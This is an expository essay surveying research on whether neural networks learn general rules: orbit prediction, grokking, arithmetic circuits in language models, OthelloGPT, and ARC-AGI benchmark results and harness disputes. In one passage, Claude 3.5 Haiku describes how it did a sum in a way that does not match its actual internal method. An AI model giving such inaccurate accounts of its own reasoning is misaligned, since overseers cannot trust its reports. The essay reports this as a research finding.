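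By these standards, the robot programs that reached for a can of soup after someone had removed it are a fairly strong case for the critics. The programs succeeded at the ordinary task, so they could see the table and control the arm. We would also expect a program to reach for a missing can if it had learned a sequence of movements but not how the right movement depends on where things are. But part of the network may have registered that the can was gone without affecting the part that moved the arm. The most direct way to find out is to look inside the network, as Millière and Rathkopf say of language models.

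## What trained networks turn out to compute

Researchers can look inside a network to find out whether it follows a general rule or relies on many tricks that each cover a few cases. They have done this most thoroughly for planetary orbits, simple arithmetic and board games, because they already know the correct rules and can check a network against them.

### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

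In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which let astronomers predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also covers tides and falling apples, which Kepler's ellipses do not.

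Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained to predict orbits, as Kepler could, would also learn Newton's mechanics. They simulated ten million solar systems and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so that the positions resembled words. A transformer with 109 million parameters then learned to predict the next position. On solar systems outside its training data, its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that from assuming the planet had not moved.

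To find out what lay behind these predictions, Vafa and colleagues used what they call an inductive bias probe. The theorems on causal models read an agent's knowledge off its choices, and this probe reads a network's assumptions off the way it learns new tasks from a few examples. It has five steps:

1. The researchers choose the "state", meaning the facts that fix everything else if the supposed world model is right. For an orbit these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
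2. They invent many small tasks whose right answers depend only on the state. For orbits they made 100 tasks with 100 examples each.
3. They retrain a separate copy of the network on each task.
4. They give every copy the same new inputs and compare the answers.
5. They do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly.

Suppose copies of a network are each trained on one of 100 tasks, and each task randomly assigns "yes" or "no" to every position in a board game. Two games reach the same position by different routes, and a third reaches a different position. If the network relies on the position, its copies will give the first two games the same answer in all 100 tasks, and the first and third the same answer in about 50. If it relies on the order of the moves, its copies will often give the first two games different answers.

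On orbits, the transformer did badly. Its copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

Vafa and colleagues then retrained the network to predict forces. They supplied 1% of the true forces along the orbits of our solar system's planets, and the network got the rest badly wrong. They also retrained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To find the law its predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, which searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different laws, all nonsensical. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time.

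The oracle had an advantage because it received the masses as well as the positions, while the transformer received only positions. A small planet's mass can hardly be inferred from its orbit, since a marble in the Earth's place would also take a year to go round the sun. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by training another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be inferred from their movements. The implied law was then m₁/eʳ, which at least weakens with distance but is still wrong. The original network also predicted the direction of the force poorly, even though direction does not depend on mass.

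### How the network came to represent forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to choices in the network's design and training. The first was the use of 7,000 bins, each with a token that starts as a random list of 768 numbers. Neighbouring bins therefore start out no more related than any other two, and the network has to learn from data which ones are close together. To examine the network that Vafa's team had released, they used a linear probe, which tries to calculate a known quantity as a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers. The best probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. In the network's internal map, a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. A network with such a poor map cannot easily work out the distances that Newton's law depends on.

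More data improved the map, but slowly. In simpler experiments with waves along a line, Liu and colleagues found that the map's error, 1 − R², was roughly proportional to

V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Ten times as many bins therefore require about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. In larger runs the benefit of extra data shrank further.

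Entering the coordinates as ordinary numbers removes the need for a map, but it lets small errors build up. The network uses each prediction as input for the next one, so the errors grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct such errors. With the best noise level, the network that used ordinary numbers beat the best version with bins at every amount of data they tried.

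This network had learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When it could use 100 past positions, probes recovered the ellipse's size and shape almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When Liu and colleagues restricted it to the last two positions, the force probe rose to about 0.999 and the ellipse probes fell to about 0.9.

A network with a short memory is more likely to learn Newton's law of gravity, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, in units where the sun's pull at that distance is also 1, and an astronomer records its position every 0.2 units of time. The last two positions were (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). Moving in a straight line would take the planet to (1.020, 0.199) next, but it will actually be at (0.980, 0.199). The difference is 0.04 towards the sun, which is the pull multiplied by 0.2². A network that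 has only two positions must compute this correction at every step, which amounts to computing the force. A network that has 100 positions can instead find the ellipse and continue along it.

The exchange supports the critics' claim that a network can score highly without learning the underlying concept, since the first network predicted new solar systems almost perfectly but could not apply Newton's law. It counts against the stronger claim that networks fitted to data can never learn more than curves, because the same general kind of network came to represent forces after Liu and colleagues made changes that contained no information about gravity.

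The network with the longer memory predicted positions more accurately than the one that represented forces best. This result is harder for defenders of scale to explain, because lower loss did not lead to Newton's force law. They can reply that every orbit in these experiments was an exact ellipse, so fitting ellipses was a good solution. A spacecraft that fires its engines, or a comet that passes close to Jupiter, would leave its ellipse, and training on enough such cases might favour the force law. Neither team trained on any. Even so, people decided how much the network could remember, and Brooks had said that such successes depend on this kind of human contribution.

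Liu and colleagues' evidence is also incomplete, because a linear probe can find information that a network does not use, and they did not repeat the retraining on forces. Their sun had the same mass in every orbit, so they could not test whether the network had learned how force depends on mass. In *JEPA-Anything* (2026), another network trained on simulated orbits had internal frequencies that matched Kepler's rule relating a planet's speed of revolution to the size of its orbit, with a fitted exponent of −1.4991 compared with the true value of −1.5. The researchers again knew which relation to look for.

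Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the 7,000 bins but changed other parts of the setup. They trained a network to predict angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, as well as the next position. This reduced the average squared error of its forecasts over five runs by 84%. They also tried a version that gave positions relative to the star and added a training task linking changes in the network's internal state to the planet's movement. After retraining on a few true forces, the average cosine of the angle between predicted and true force was 0.54 for this version and 0.34 for the plain one, where 1 is perfect. A cosine of 0.54 is still an angle of about 57 degrees, far from Newton's law, and the figure fell to 0.41 when the star's mass doubled. These force results came from a single pretraining run.

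### Adding on a circle

Small networks have learned an exact rule in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, so five hours after nine is two. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, to add each pair and give the remainder after division by 113. It quickly memorised those pairs and failed on the others, but after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump "grokking".

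When Nanda and colleagues took the network apart, they found that it placed each number on a circle and added angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The sum is 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is the position of 2. The network stores sines and cosines, not angles, and combines them with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

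For 9 and 5 this gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60°.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. On the 12-hour clock, the right answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbour, 3, scores 0.87. A second circle, on which each hour is 150°, helps to separate them:

| Possible answer | Score at 30° an hour | Score at 150° an hour | Total |
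|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

With 113 numbers, any single circle gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network used five circles, which together reduce the best wrong answer's score to about half the right one's. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five from the network's output raised its loss sharply, while removing everything except the five lowered its loss by 70%.

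The network began building this rule long before its test accuracy improved. Someone testing it halfway through would have seen it fail on new pairs and might have concluded that it could only memorise. Accuracy jumped when a training penalty on large parameters removed the memorised answers, and without that penalty or a similar one the networks did not grok. This fits the argument that compact rules win because they need fewer resources, but only if something in training penalises memorising. The rule is also general only for numbers up to 112, since the network has no way to take in larger ones.

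Researchers can miss such a rule if they use the wrong tool. Earlier analyses used a mathematical tool suited to addition, which made networks trained on modular multiplication appear to use a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that these networks turn multiplication into addition by working with powers of one number. With division by 7, for example, 3² leaves 2 and 3⁴ leaves 4, so 2 × 4 corresponds to 3⁶, which leaves 1.

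### Tricks and rules in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and the first close studies found that they use less tidy methods than Nanda's circles. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four models, mainly Meta's Llama 3 8B, on problems such as 226 − 68. It found neurons that responded to simple patterns. One became active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and raised the model's scores for numbers in that range. Others responded to remainders, or to whether a number in the question was even. No single neuron of this kind is enough to determine the answer. If one favours answers between 150 and 180 and another favours answers ending in 8, the model still needs something else to choose between 158, 168 and 178.

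Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems with that pattern fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. The model had many relevant heuristics even for problems it got wrong, but together they didn't raise the right answer's score enough.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, did addition. To add 36 and 59, the model used two pathways at once. One approximated the answer, while the other found the last digit from something like a stored table, in which 6 and 9 give 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do, so its explanation was poor evidence of the method it had used.

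Newer work suggests that some of these tricks are parts of a more general rule. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, instead of using a 12-month circle. It uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one part of the model, that do much of this computation. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in that part left it at 86%.

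The 28 neurons form groups, and each group computes the sum on a circle that repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. For example, a neuron that responds only to even sums belongs to the circle that repeats every two numbers, though it looks like an isolated trick on its own. Neurons that seem unrelated when examined individually can therefore carry out a rule together. This does not show that Nikankin and colleagues were wrong, because they studied all four operations and argued that circles were only part of the mechanism, while Feucht and colleagues examined only addition, in one model. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) adds that different language models develop similar repeating patterns for numbers without necessarily learning the same functional structure, so finding the patterns is not enough to show that a model has learned the rule.

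Feucht and colleagues also found that the model could compute the correct sum and still answer a month question wrongly. They copied its internal values from a month question into an ordinary addition problem, and the model then tended to print the sum from the month question. When it had answered the month question wrongly, it still printed the correct sum in 63% of trials. For "twenty months after October", the model could compute 30 but fail to convert it to June. In Firestone's terms, it had the competence to add but performed badly at a later step.

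Changes of wording may cause similar failures. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and computer code. The models used a shared set of neurons for all three forms. When a model solved a calculation in one form but failed in another, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the model had the right machinery, but in the wrong state. But the copied activity probably already carried the answer, so the experiment does not show why the model failed on the other form.

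### What Othello models know about the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. Probes could still read the colour of the disc on each square from the network's internal values. When the researchers changed those values, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Many people took this as evidence that predicting a sequence can produce a world model.

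Others have since disputed how good that model is. A 2024 analysis on the forum LessWrong, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argued that the network uses many separate rules. Vafa and colleagues applied their probe to Othello networks whose preferred moves were legal about 99% of the time or more. When they retrained the networks on small new tasks, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves. This is a reasonable result, because the original training rewarded the networks for predicting moves, not for remembering every disc.

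But learning to predict moves had given the networks a good deal of useful information about the board, even if they did not rely on the whole board when they had only a few examples to learn from. Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer to predict which player had more discs, which the legal moves alone do not determine. It was right 95.6% of the time if it had first learned to predict moves, and 75.4% if it had not.

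### Understanding in degrees

Some philosophers use findings like these to treat understanding as a scale rather than a yes-or-no question. Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three levels. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects the different ways in which one thing can appear. It understands the state of the world if it connects facts and tracks changes, as an Othello network does with the discs. It has principled understanding if it replaces a list of facts with a rule that links them, as Nanda's network did with its memorised sums. They add that a model's understanding is still very different from a human's, partly because models run several mechanisms side by side.

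In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes that a system understands a property of a thing if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, is connected to the thing in a stable way and supports reliable predictions. A regularity is real if a description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts much better than chance. Understanding therefore requires more than memorising, and a compact model that works in many conditions counts as a high degree of it. Freeborn thinks that current networks often understand in this sense, but that their understanding is "fractured". It consists of pieces that work locally, with few unifying principles, and its internal variables often do not match natural ones such as force.

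A critic can object that this standard for understanding is too weak. A pocket calculator contains a compact and reliable rule for addition, but few people would say it understands numbers. Freeborn partly accepts the objection, since he offers a deliberately thin notion of understanding and does not claim it captures the strongest kinds of scientific understanding.

Shortcuts are a more serious difficulty. Castro and colleagues' prostate model might have learned the rule "sharp images mean cancer", which is short and predicts better than chance at the hospital that supplied the data. Freeborn can say that the rule shows little understanding because it stops working at another clinic. But then the degree of understanding depends on how widely a mechanism works, and a researcher who has found the mechanism still has to test it in new conditions or work out where it would fail.

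## Whether more computation solves unfamiliar puzzles

It is hard to find conditions that are new to a model trained on much of the internet. François Chollet has tried to create them with puzzles that each follow their own rule, so that no system can have practised it beforehand. AI systems used to fail at these puzzles but now solve most of them. Some systems needed enormous amounts of computation, so people disagree about whether they worked out the rules or tried possibilities until one fitted.

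### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that a high score on a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with prior knowledge or training data. They can build chess knowledge into a program or let it play millions of games against itself, and in either case it may be no better at learning anything else. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill. For a task on which a system reaches a given level of skill, a simplified version of his formula is

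intelligence ≈ generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Chollet expresses all three quantities as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Generalisation difficulty is the share of that program missing from the best solution to the training examples. Priors are the share the system has at the start. Experience is the relevant information the system receives in training, which can exceed the whole program if a slow learner needs the same information many times.

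Suppose two systems both solve 80% of a set of new puzzles whose generalisation difficulty is 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.2. The first needs experience of 0.2, so its ratio of difficulty to priors plus experience is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The second needs experience of 2.8, so its ratio is 0.6/3 = 0.2. By this measure, the first system is 7.5 times as intelligent as the second, despite their equal scores.

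Nobody can calculate these values exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. The ratio also leaves out computation, so a system that tried a trillion answers internally before giving one would not score lower for it. To account for computation, Chollet's benchmarks report the cost of achieving each score.

### From program search to long reasoning

Chollet published his first set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 paper. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which he defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently.) *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) describes a task with two worked examples. Each example shows a grid with some red line segments, then the same grid with light-blue diamonds drawn symmetrically around the lines. The solver must draw the diamonds on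 a new grid with different red lines. It gets two attempts, and every cell must be right. The task requires a notion of symmetry but no language or knowledge of the world.

One way to solve such puzzles is brute-force search. A programmer writes a library of operations, such as "rotate", "recolour" and "keep the largest object", and the computer tries combinations until one turns every example input into its output. With 100 operations there are 10,000 two-step programs, 100 million four-step programs and a trillion six-step ones. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, a search of this kind won the first competition, in 2020, by solving about 20% of the private tasks.

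Language models that answered without first reasoning at length did badly, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the latest such models still did badly in March 2026. Years of larger models and more training data had brought little progress, which counts against the simplest form of the view that scale is enough. Test-time computation, which is computation spent on a problem after training, raised scores substantially. In 2024, competitors reached 53.5% by briefly retraining a network on each puzzle's own examples. That December, Chollet reported that OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, had scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

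The Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules, often in steps that depend on one another, which makes exhaustive search much less useful. They are harder for people too. Vahdati and colleagues report that the average test-taker solved 60%, although panels of people solved every puzzle.

| Date | System | Test | Score | Cost or conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
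| 2020 | Program search | ARC-AGI-1 | about 20% | Competition |
| December 2024 | o3, high computation | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | About $4,500 a task |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 90.5% | About $12 a task |
| 2025 | NVARC | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | Competition, small computing budget |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | ARC-AGI-2 | 84.6% | About $14 a task |
| December 2026 | Fields Model | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | Competition, offline |

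Competition entries can use only $50 of computation for 120 tasks, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with the Fields Model entry, which used open-source AI and had no internet access, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Three other teams also passed 85%.

Vahdati and colleagues concluded early in 2026 that systems of every type solved only a half to a third as many puzzles on ARC-AGI-2 as on ARC-AGI-1, and that this revealed a fundamental weakness in combining rules. This conclusion fits poorly with their own figures, in which Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 96% on the first test and 84.6% on the second, at about twice the cost per task. The 2026 competition results weaken it further. Their account of cost is better supported. They note that the 390-fold fall in cost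 between o3 and GPT-5.2 Pro came largely from running fewer attempts in parallel, so much of o3's computation was evidently unnecessary for a score at that level.

### A solver that costs almost nothing

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, a 2026 paper by Case and Danger, describes a solver called AlexNot that contains no neural network. It looks for the program that describes a puzzle's examples most compactly, on the principle that a shorter description is more likely to capture the real rule. It repeatedly varies its candidate programs and keeps the better ones, guided by hand-written detectors for common patterns.

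AlexNot solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public tasks at a cost of $0.000035 each, or 30 seconds on an ordinary processor. Gemini 3 Deep Think solved six times the share for about 390,000 times the price. A bigger budget alone would not close that gap, because an exhaustive search with 100 operations could need 390,000 times as much computation to add fewer than three steps to each program. A system that solves more tasks must be better at choosing which programs to try, and large models learn to do this in training.

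The comparison is less one-sided by Chollet's measure than by score. AlexNot has almost no experience, although its pattern detectors count as priors, and its authors chose them with these puzzles in mind. A person can also read its programs to check whether a solution uses the real rule or only fits the examples. Case and Danger do not want AI to return to hand-written symbols alone. They combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, and the pair scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. The two methods therefore probably solve partly different puzzles.

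Small neural networks can do well too. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data, that solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one graphics chip. The same design scored about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Its developers had built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into the network, which is the kind of human contribution Brooks said people overlook.

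### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small video games instead of static puzzles. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine things the player could have learned from earlier ones.

To keep the games unfamiliar, the Foundation published 25 as a demonstration and held back 110, which it designed to be harder and to have little in common with the public ones. It also checked for games that were too similar. Two games probably were if one program could play both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs.

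Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation accepted a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means some people can solve each one. Many games had six or more successful players, but an average person would not necessarily finish them all.

The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. For each completed level it is

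(h / a)²

where h is the number of actions a fairly efficient human player took and a is the number the system took. If the person needed 10 actions and the system 100, the system gets (10/100)² = 1% for the level. If it needed 20, it gets 25%. A system can earn slightly more than full marks on a level by beating the human figure, up to a cap. In practice the Foundation stops a model after about five times the human number of actions, so a model that needed ten times as many would get nothing.

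Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1 to 5, which add up to 15. A model that finishes the first two levels with twice as many actions as the person, then gets stuck, scores (1 + 2) × 0.25 / 15 = 5%. A model can therefore make some real progress and still get a low score.

The formula penalises trying things out in the game, but it does not count reasoning, tool use or retries inside the model as actions. A model could consider a million sequences of moves before making one, as Deep Blue searched before each move, and still get full marks. But Deep Blue's programmers had given it the rules of chess, whereas an ARC-AGI-3 player has to discover the rules by acting. Until it has roughly the right ones, a search will produce plans that fail. So the score measures how much a system learns from each action. In terms of Chollet's ratio, it includes the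 experience a system gains during the test but not anything it learned in training.

### New games mistaken for old ones

At first the leading models failed almost completely. *ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.50% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.20% for GPT-5.4. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports similarly low scores for the next models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The ARC Prize Foundation reviewed 160 recordings of these models' games to find out why they failed.

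The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the most common problem was that a model identified the effects of single actions but did not connect them. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth action that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. But it never inferred that it had to line up the container before using the paint to copy a picture shown in the corner.

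The models also mistook new games for old ones, including Tetris, Pong and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 suggested that one game might be Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, because brick-like shapes appeared at the top of the screen. The game was actually about combining keys. Relying on such resemblances is a shortcut, and it used up actions that could have shown how the game worked. Critics predict this behaviour, and the models' written reasoning supports their account more directly than the scores do. Such reasoning can be unreliable, as Claude's explanation of its own addition was, but here the models' actions matched the mistaken theory.

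### The same model with different software

Scores rose quickly in the summer. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI objected that the Foundation's harness had lowered its model's score. A harness is the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation's harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI ran the model with two settings of its own, which kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of cutting it off, and the model scored 38.3%.

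Chollet replied that he would not accept harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He did not object to general settings that were available to every customer and not developed for ARC-AGI-3, provided that companies reported the settings and the cost. The Foundation now gives some models two scores, one with its standard harness and one with the provider adapter. The standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects, and the provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between actions.

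On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The December figures below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | With provider's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
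| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

With the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum. The maximum setting cost less, about $26,000 compared with $48,000, because Astra reasoned more before each move and so needed far fewer moves. With the adapter, it scored at least 98.4% at every setting from medium upwards. Under the standard harness, Astra probably spent much of the extra effort reconstructing conclusions that the harness had discarded.

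Astra was still expensive compared with people. The best run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or $342 a game. The Foundation paid human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or between $13 and $21 a game. But in a run with the adapter at maximum effort, Astra averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline, according to R&D World.

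### Adaptation, practice or software

The case for real adaptation rests partly on how Astra played. ARC Prize reports that it turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing the mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the game's state and plan its moves. The spring models had failed at something similar, identifying separate effects without connecting them. Astra's approach also gives some support to Marcus's case for explicit symbols, although Astra devised its own notation. Within each game, Astra's rules met the working definition of understanding, because they kept producing good moves when later levels rearranged the pieces.

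Astra may have practised on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could do this with the older puzzles, by having a model invent and solve new ones, checking the solutions automatically and training on the reasoning that worked. Training on millions of such puzzles might produce what Hasson and colleagues call direct fit. The Foundation believes that something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not companies intended it. It cites Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning on an ARC-AGI-2 task, in which the model correctly matched the number 3 to green and 6 to magenta although the prompt had not mentioned the colours or the name of the test.

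Practice can explain less of the success on ARC-AGI-3. A model trained on a million invented games might have learned that keys usually move things and that matching a picture in the corner often wins, but it would still have to find out what the keys do in a game the Foundation had designed to be different. Such training would still add greatly to the experience in Chollet's ratio, and the published scores do not show how much of it Astra had. If practice on this format was the main cause of Astra's success, Astra should do much worse than people on new games with a different kind of display and controls.

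Outside researchers cannot easily check the result. *Schema* (2026), which describes an agent that writes programs to model unknown games, used the 25 public games because the Foundation does not release the others for general academic use. The Foundation says scores on the public games are not a valid measure of progress, since developers can prepare for those games.

The harness should be judged by what it adds. Researchers at Duke University built one for Opus 4.6 with a few public games in mind. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score on another stayed at 0%. The Foundation concluded that people had supplied a strategy that did not transfer. The provider adapter contains no strategy for playing games and only preserves work the model has already done. It therefore removes an obstacle to performance in Firestone's sense, and Astra's score of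 99.9% is a better measure of its ability to work out rules than its score of 62.7%. The lower score measures how well a model decides what to write down when it is about to forget everything else, which may also matter in practice.

The format in which models receive the games may be another obstacle. A person sees a picture, while a model may get a list of 4,096 numbers, one for each cell. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that results on ARC-AGI-3 depend on perception, not planning. The Foundation had drawn the opposite conclusion from the Duke experiment, because the right strategy let Opus 4.6 succeed with the same input. That experiment shows that Opus 4.6 could perceive the grid in that game, but difficulty with perception could still make models use more actions in other games.

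Entries in the ARC-AGI-3 competition run offline on one graphics chip for at most nine hours, yet Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, Faisal reports. That is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score with the standard harness, though on a different set of private games. In June, the leading entry was a small open language model that ARC Prize describes as playing by writing and running code. These teams prepared their systems for ARC-AGI-3, so a high score can come from a specialised system as well as a general one. Astra's result is more impressive because the same model also writes software and proves theorems.

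### Chollet's position and the next test

In April, when the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, Chollet said that any rapid improvement on it would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Five months later, one model had a nearly perfect score. His Foundation has accepted the result, and a tester quoted in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

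The Foundation does not think this means AGI has arrived. *ARC-AGI-3* argued in the spring that models reason well only in fields where they have enough knowledge and a way to check answers exactly, whereas human reasoning is not tied to knowledge of a field. This overstates the difference, because subject matter affects human reasoning too. In a card puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, most people fail to pick the cards that would test an abstract rule, but most succeed when the rule is about under-age drinking. Astra's success also weakens the argument, because the games were meant to require no specialised knowledge and did not tell players what counted as winning.

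By December the Foundation had changed its objection. Faisal reports its view that leading AI systems can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them, but still lack invention. The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not just applying known ones.

The Foundation has always described its tests as measures of the remaining gap between AI and people, and it expects to replace each test once AI systems master it. A critic could say that Chollet keeps changing the standard for success, but unlike critics who fall back on Searle's argument, he publishes tests that AI can pass and says beforehand what passing would mean. Still, a perfect score on such a test shows only that the designers have run out of puzzles of that type that are easy for people and hard for machines.

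## Whether language models reason beyond their training examples

New questions are harder to devise in ordinary language than as secret games like those of ARC-AGI-3, because a large model may already have been trained on something similar. Many models also generate intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Critics suspect that these steps imitate worked solutions in the training text and will go wrong where no such solution exists.

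### Models that had seen only letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models from scratch on strings of letters to control what was in the training data. The models learned two operations. One moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. The other moves the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. Each problem specified two operations to apply in turn, and the model had to write the intermediate string and then the answer.

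The models got every problem completely right when it used a pair of operations from the training data, but only 0.01% completely right when it used an unseen pair of familiar operations. Suppose the unseen pair is moving each letter 13 places through the alphabet, then doing it again. Given ABCD, a model should write NOPQ and then ABCD, because two moves of 13 bring each letter back to where it started. The models always got the intermediate string right but almost never the final answer. They continued as if the problem used the most similar pair they knew, which would turn NOPQ into OPQN.

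Models made the opposite error when they were trained on one order of the operations and tested on the reverse. Both orders turn ABCD into OPQN, but the intermediate string is NOPQ in one and BCDA in the other. The models always gave the right answer and always wrote the wrong intermediate string, so a correct answer was no evidence that the written steps were correct.

This is strong evidence that these models had not learned the operations as separate tools they could combine. The models also scored 0% when a problem used an operation missing from their training data, but that is much weaker evidence, because a person who had seen only the strings would not know what an unfamiliar operation did either. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to make four.

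Zhao and colleagues support their account with a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples, and Δ measures how much the test distribution differs from the training distribution, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A new pair of operations never occurs in training, so Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss. The theorem is therefore consistent with models failing on new combinations but does not imply that they will.

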